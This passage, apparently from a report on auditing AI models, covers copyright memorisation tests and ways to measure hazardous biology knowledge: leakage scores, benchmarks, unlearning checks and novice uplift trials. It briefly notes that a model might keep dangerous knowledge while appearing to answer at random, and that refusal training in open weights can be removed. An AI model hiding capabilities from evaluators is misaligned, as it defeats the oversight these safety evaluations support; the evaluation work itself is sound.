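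Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that near access-freeness is based on a misunderstanding of the law. Showing that a model would have produced the same text without the plaintiff's book is no defence if the model would have copied it from another source. Cohen concedes the point. If an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the defendant had access to the work through the model. Near access-freeness can help only by making such outputs less likely.

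The objection applies to any attempt to defend an infringing output by comparing models trained with and without a work. Duplicates of the work can make the difference between the models look small, but they do not weaken the author's claim. An auditor making this comparison should remove every copy and adaptation of the work, as the clean-room definition requires.

Since nobody can verify that a user is blameless, Cohen proposes a simpler rule for deciding who should pay when a model trained with differential privacy produces an infringing copy. The developer would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for each side could examine the data and testify about it without reconstructing what the user knew or intended.

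## Choosing a test for hazardous knowledge

Most of the earlier methods are poorly suited to testing for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. They were meant to protect specific people, such as a patient whose data might leak or an author whose work might be copied. Here the aim is to protect the public, and there is no single record or work to test for.

Hazardous knowledge is spread over many documents, so a model could have a strong differential-privacy guarantee for every scientific paper in its training data and still teach what those papers have in common. A membership test shows only that the developer trained the model on a certain paper. Extraction tests check for particular wording, so they can miss a dangerous answer that is worded differently. The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, includes instructions for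 rewriting a technical document as a lecture or an exam. Either version could teach the content without repeating a sentence from the original.

An auditor has to find out what a user can do after using the model that they could not do before. The auditor can measure what the user comes to believe or what the user can accomplish.

### Scoring a change in belief

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave this formula for impermissible information leakage, based on the observer's belief in the dangerous correct answer:

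leakage = posterior × ln(posterior / prior)

The logarithm alone depends only on how many times more probable the answer now seems to the observer. Multiplying by the posterior also takes account of how sure the observer has become:

| Prior | Posterior | Logarithm alone | Impermissible information leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |

Belief in the right answer grows ninefold in both rows. The first observer would now probably act on that answer, while the second still considers it less than 1% likely.

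The score doesn't count confidence in harmless answers. Suppose a question has four options and the observer starts with a 25% belief in each. A reply that makes the observer certain of the dangerous correct answer scores ln 4, or about 1.39, while one that makes the observer certain of a wrong answer scores zero, although both remove the same amount of uncertainty. Mutual information would be the same for both replies, but a developer has no safety reason to prevent the second. An evaluator using g-leakage could get a similar effect by giving wrong answers no value.

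The score can still rank cases oddly. An observer who goes from 0.001 to 0.5 scores 3.11, more than one who goes from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the second ends up much surer of the answer. An auditor should therefore publish the prior and posterior as well as the score.

### Leakage over several answers

Safety tests often judge one output at a time. Glukhov and colleagues calculate the observer's posterior belief from everything the observer has read, so their score can detect answers that reveal little separately but a lot together. Suppose an observer starts with a belief of 10%, and each of four answers triples the odds. The belief rises to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. The first answer scores 0.23, and a reviewer might reasonably allow it, but the four together score 1.98. When they tried the measure on questions about biological and chemical hazards, they found that a model with safety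 filters still leaked impermissible information.

A developer can limit total leakage by limiting how much each answer leaks. If each answer leaks at most a set amount on average, whatever the observer's prior, then *k* answers leak at most *k* times that amount, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. To keep the total leakage from 100 independent answers below 0.5, the developer has to keep the leakage from each one below 0.005.

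### The cost to legitimate users

Such a limit also withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to ask. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple method that sometimes gives the model's real answer and otherwise returns nothing. If the limit is below the worst-case leakage, the chance of a real answer is:

chance of an answer = limit per answer / worst-case average leakage per answer

If the worst case is 2 and the limit is 0.1, a vaccine researcher gets a real answer one time in 20. With the limit of 0.005 from the previous example, that falls to one time in 400.

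More selective methods could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that they also have a cost. Under any method that meets the limit, the most a legitimate user can learn from an answer is the sum of three amounts:

- the limit itself
- whatever the user wants to know that the dangerous answer would not settle
- whatever the reply reveals in favour of harmless answers.

A researcher who needs the dangerous answer itself can therefore learn very little of it. Someone with an unrelated question may lose almost nothing.

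The proof assumes that a developer treats a question the same way no matter who asks it. In a post about the biology safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes widening access through better classifiers and trusted access programmes, because the abilities that could help someone develop a weapon also help researchers develop treatments. Checking who is asking avoids part of the trade-off, but only if the checks work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring.

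### Limits of the belief score

The auditor has to assume a particular observer. In practice this observer is a language model, and its probabilities for the possible answers serve as its beliefs. If the model can already answer questions on the subject well, its probability for an answer might rise from 0.8 to 0.9, for a score of only 0.11, although the same responses could have raised a novice's probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

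The formula also needs a list of dangerous answers. A multiple-choice question supplies one, but nobody can list every workable plan for a complicated task. Even a partial list can be hazardous. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the experts who wrote a scoring guide for one of the company's tests left out several key items so that the guide would not teach anything dangerous.

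Choosing the right option on a multiple-choice test is much easier than carrying out the task, so a high score shows that the observer gained knowledge, but not that they could use it.

### Knowledge benchmarks

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions directly. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Even four statements allow 16 possible selections, so guessing rarely succeeds.

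OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a developer uses such scores to make a decision. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI ran four tests and compared each score with a threshold based on human experts. On the virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile.

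| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Without this rule, GPT-6 Astra would have failed the third test. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it makes the last column an upper limit on what the model knows rather than an estimate.

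OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra should count as High, but noted that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. It is considering retiring the third and fourth tests because models may now score too well for them to be informative. Other tests have a similar problem. On a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, all 13 open models that Reflection AI compared scored between 48.3% and 61%. These scores are all well above the expert reference of 31%, so using that reference as a threshold cannot show which models are more dangerous.

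### Absent knowledge and hidden knowledge

A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data, or try to remove it after training (unlearning). *Deep Ignorance* argues that filtering gives open models safeguards that resist tampering. WMDP is meant both for measuring hazardous knowledge and for work on unlearning.

A low benchmark score is only weak evidence that either method worked. On 1,000 questions with four options each, a model with none of the relevant knowledge should usually score between 22% and 28%. A score of 15% would be suspicious, because a model can do that much worse than chance only if something leads it away from the right answers. Even a score of 25% could come from a model that still has the knowledge but has learned to answer this kind of question at random.

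Refusal rates are an even weaker measure of what a model knows. Reflection AI's open model, Beam, refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests in one test, the second-highest rate among the 13 models, but it also had the highest score on the human-pathogen test. Reflection AI had filtered personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, but it describes filters tailored to particular hazards as future work. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that releasing a model's weights may let people remove the safeguards trained into it. Anyone can download Beam's weights, so its knowledge matters more than its refusal rate.

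A stricter test measures how easily the model relearns the knowledge. The auditor trains the model a little further on the subject and tracks its score, then does the same with a similar model that never saw the material, as a control. If the unlearned model recovers its old score after 100 examples while the control needs 10,000 to reach it, the unlearned model had probably kept most of the knowledge in a form that ordinary questions did not reveal. If both models learn at the same pace, the knowledge was probably absent.

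As with a failed extraction, failing to recover the knowledge shows only that the methods the auditor tried did not work. The test also covers only the weights. An assistant with web search can look up what its developer filtered out, so an auditor should test the whole product as well.

### Trials with people

Controlled trials measure uplift directly. Researchers give only one of two comparable groups access to a model, then compare how well the groups perform a task that stands in for a dangerous one.

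Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. The novices worked either with web search alone or with web search and several leading models from 2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them. Experts using the web scored 22.2%.

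Novices in the study were roughly three and a half times as accurate with AI, which is a large effect. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline result describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The novices with AI often did worse than the models alone, so a model's benchmark score can overstate what its users will achieve. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model scored 49.2% without human help. A benchmark score can also understate what users will achieve, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

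In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with web search alone or with web search and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that modelled a process with potential for misuse. The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

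One of the trial's organizers writes in a post for METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, that the result matters because nobody knew how far a model's skill at answering virology questions would help a novice at a laboratory bench. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Laboratory work requires manual skill, and the models in the trial often suggested incorrect materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

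Because so few people finished, the trial does not show that the models were useless. Its results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to a rise of more than two and a half times. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a statistical model that combined all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

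Both trials are good evidence that a benchmark score does not translate directly into laboratory success. However, they used models that are now well over a year old, so they cannot show how much GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would help.

Small trials have also influenced release decisions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports the results of a 2025 trial by Anthropic. Participants' scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic drew on this and other tests when it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier trials of this kind had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people, so a difference between two such ratios could easily be due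 to chance.

### Uplift compared with what?

The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Suppose a model's answers leave a novice 90% sure of a dangerous fact. The same answers receive very different scores for impermissible information leakage, depending on what the novice could have learned without them:

| Baseline | Novice's belief without the model | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 10% | 1.98 |
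| Web search | 60% | 0.36 |
| An older model | 88% | 0.02 |

If the control group has no tools, the model's measured contribution includes anything the novice could have found in an encyclopedia. A control group with web search is more realistic, since almost anyone who can use a chatbot can also use a search engine, but web search is becoming harder to separate from AI. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control participants how to avoid the AI summaries in Google's results.

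Even when the control group can search the web, the result depends on what else it receives. For one task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. This was the only one of the eight sets of tasks on which AI did not help. The researchers suggest that supplying the paper removed the need to search for it, which is where a model might have helped most. That explanation is plausible, but participants accidentally received incomplete instructions for this task, so its results are less reliable than the others.

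Reflection AI used another model as its baseline. It gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. No group worked without AI. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and the median was zero in both groups.

Almost all of the difference came from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The 17 scores of zero support that conclusion even without a control group, because those users could not have scored lower without AI. The score of 56 is harder to dismiss, because one success among ten users is compatible with a true success rate anywhere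 from under 1% to about 45%, and a single capable user may be enough to cause harm.

Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 shows only whether releasing Beam adds to what people can already do. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material change relative to comparable open models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as High, although the two models' virology scores are close. Beam scored 52% on a text-only version of the test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on a version that includes images. The versions are not strictly comparable, but both scores are more than double the expert average. Beam would easily have exceeded OpenAI's threshold on that test alone.

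A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten successive models each make success 10% more likely than the one before, a developer could call every step immaterial, even though the ten steps together would make success about 2.6 times as likely.

Google defines its danger threshold by the additional harm expected relative to a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold, it may also consider what other public models can do. If a rival model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, withholding Google's model may prevent little harm. It is reasonable to keep these baselines separate, because the first shows whether a capability is dangerous and the second shows whether one company's restraint would help. But if every developer relies on the second baseline, each can cite the others' models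 to justify releasing its own.

Anthropic's post on Fable 5 describes significant uplift as giving a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Taken literally, "anywhere else" includes other companies' models, so a rival's new model could reduce Fable 5's uplift even if Fable 5 stayed the same.

The user's starting ability is part of the baseline too. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start with more ability, but that a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. For example, a model might raise a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% and a specialist team's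 from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance quadruples but rises by only 0.3 percentage points, while the team's rises by 10.

An auditor advising on a release should therefore compare at least three groups: one with web search but no AI, one with the best model already available, and one with the new model. Each group should include people with different levels of expertise. The auditor should publish every group's success rate, because a ratio alone doesn't show the baseline or how many people succeeded.
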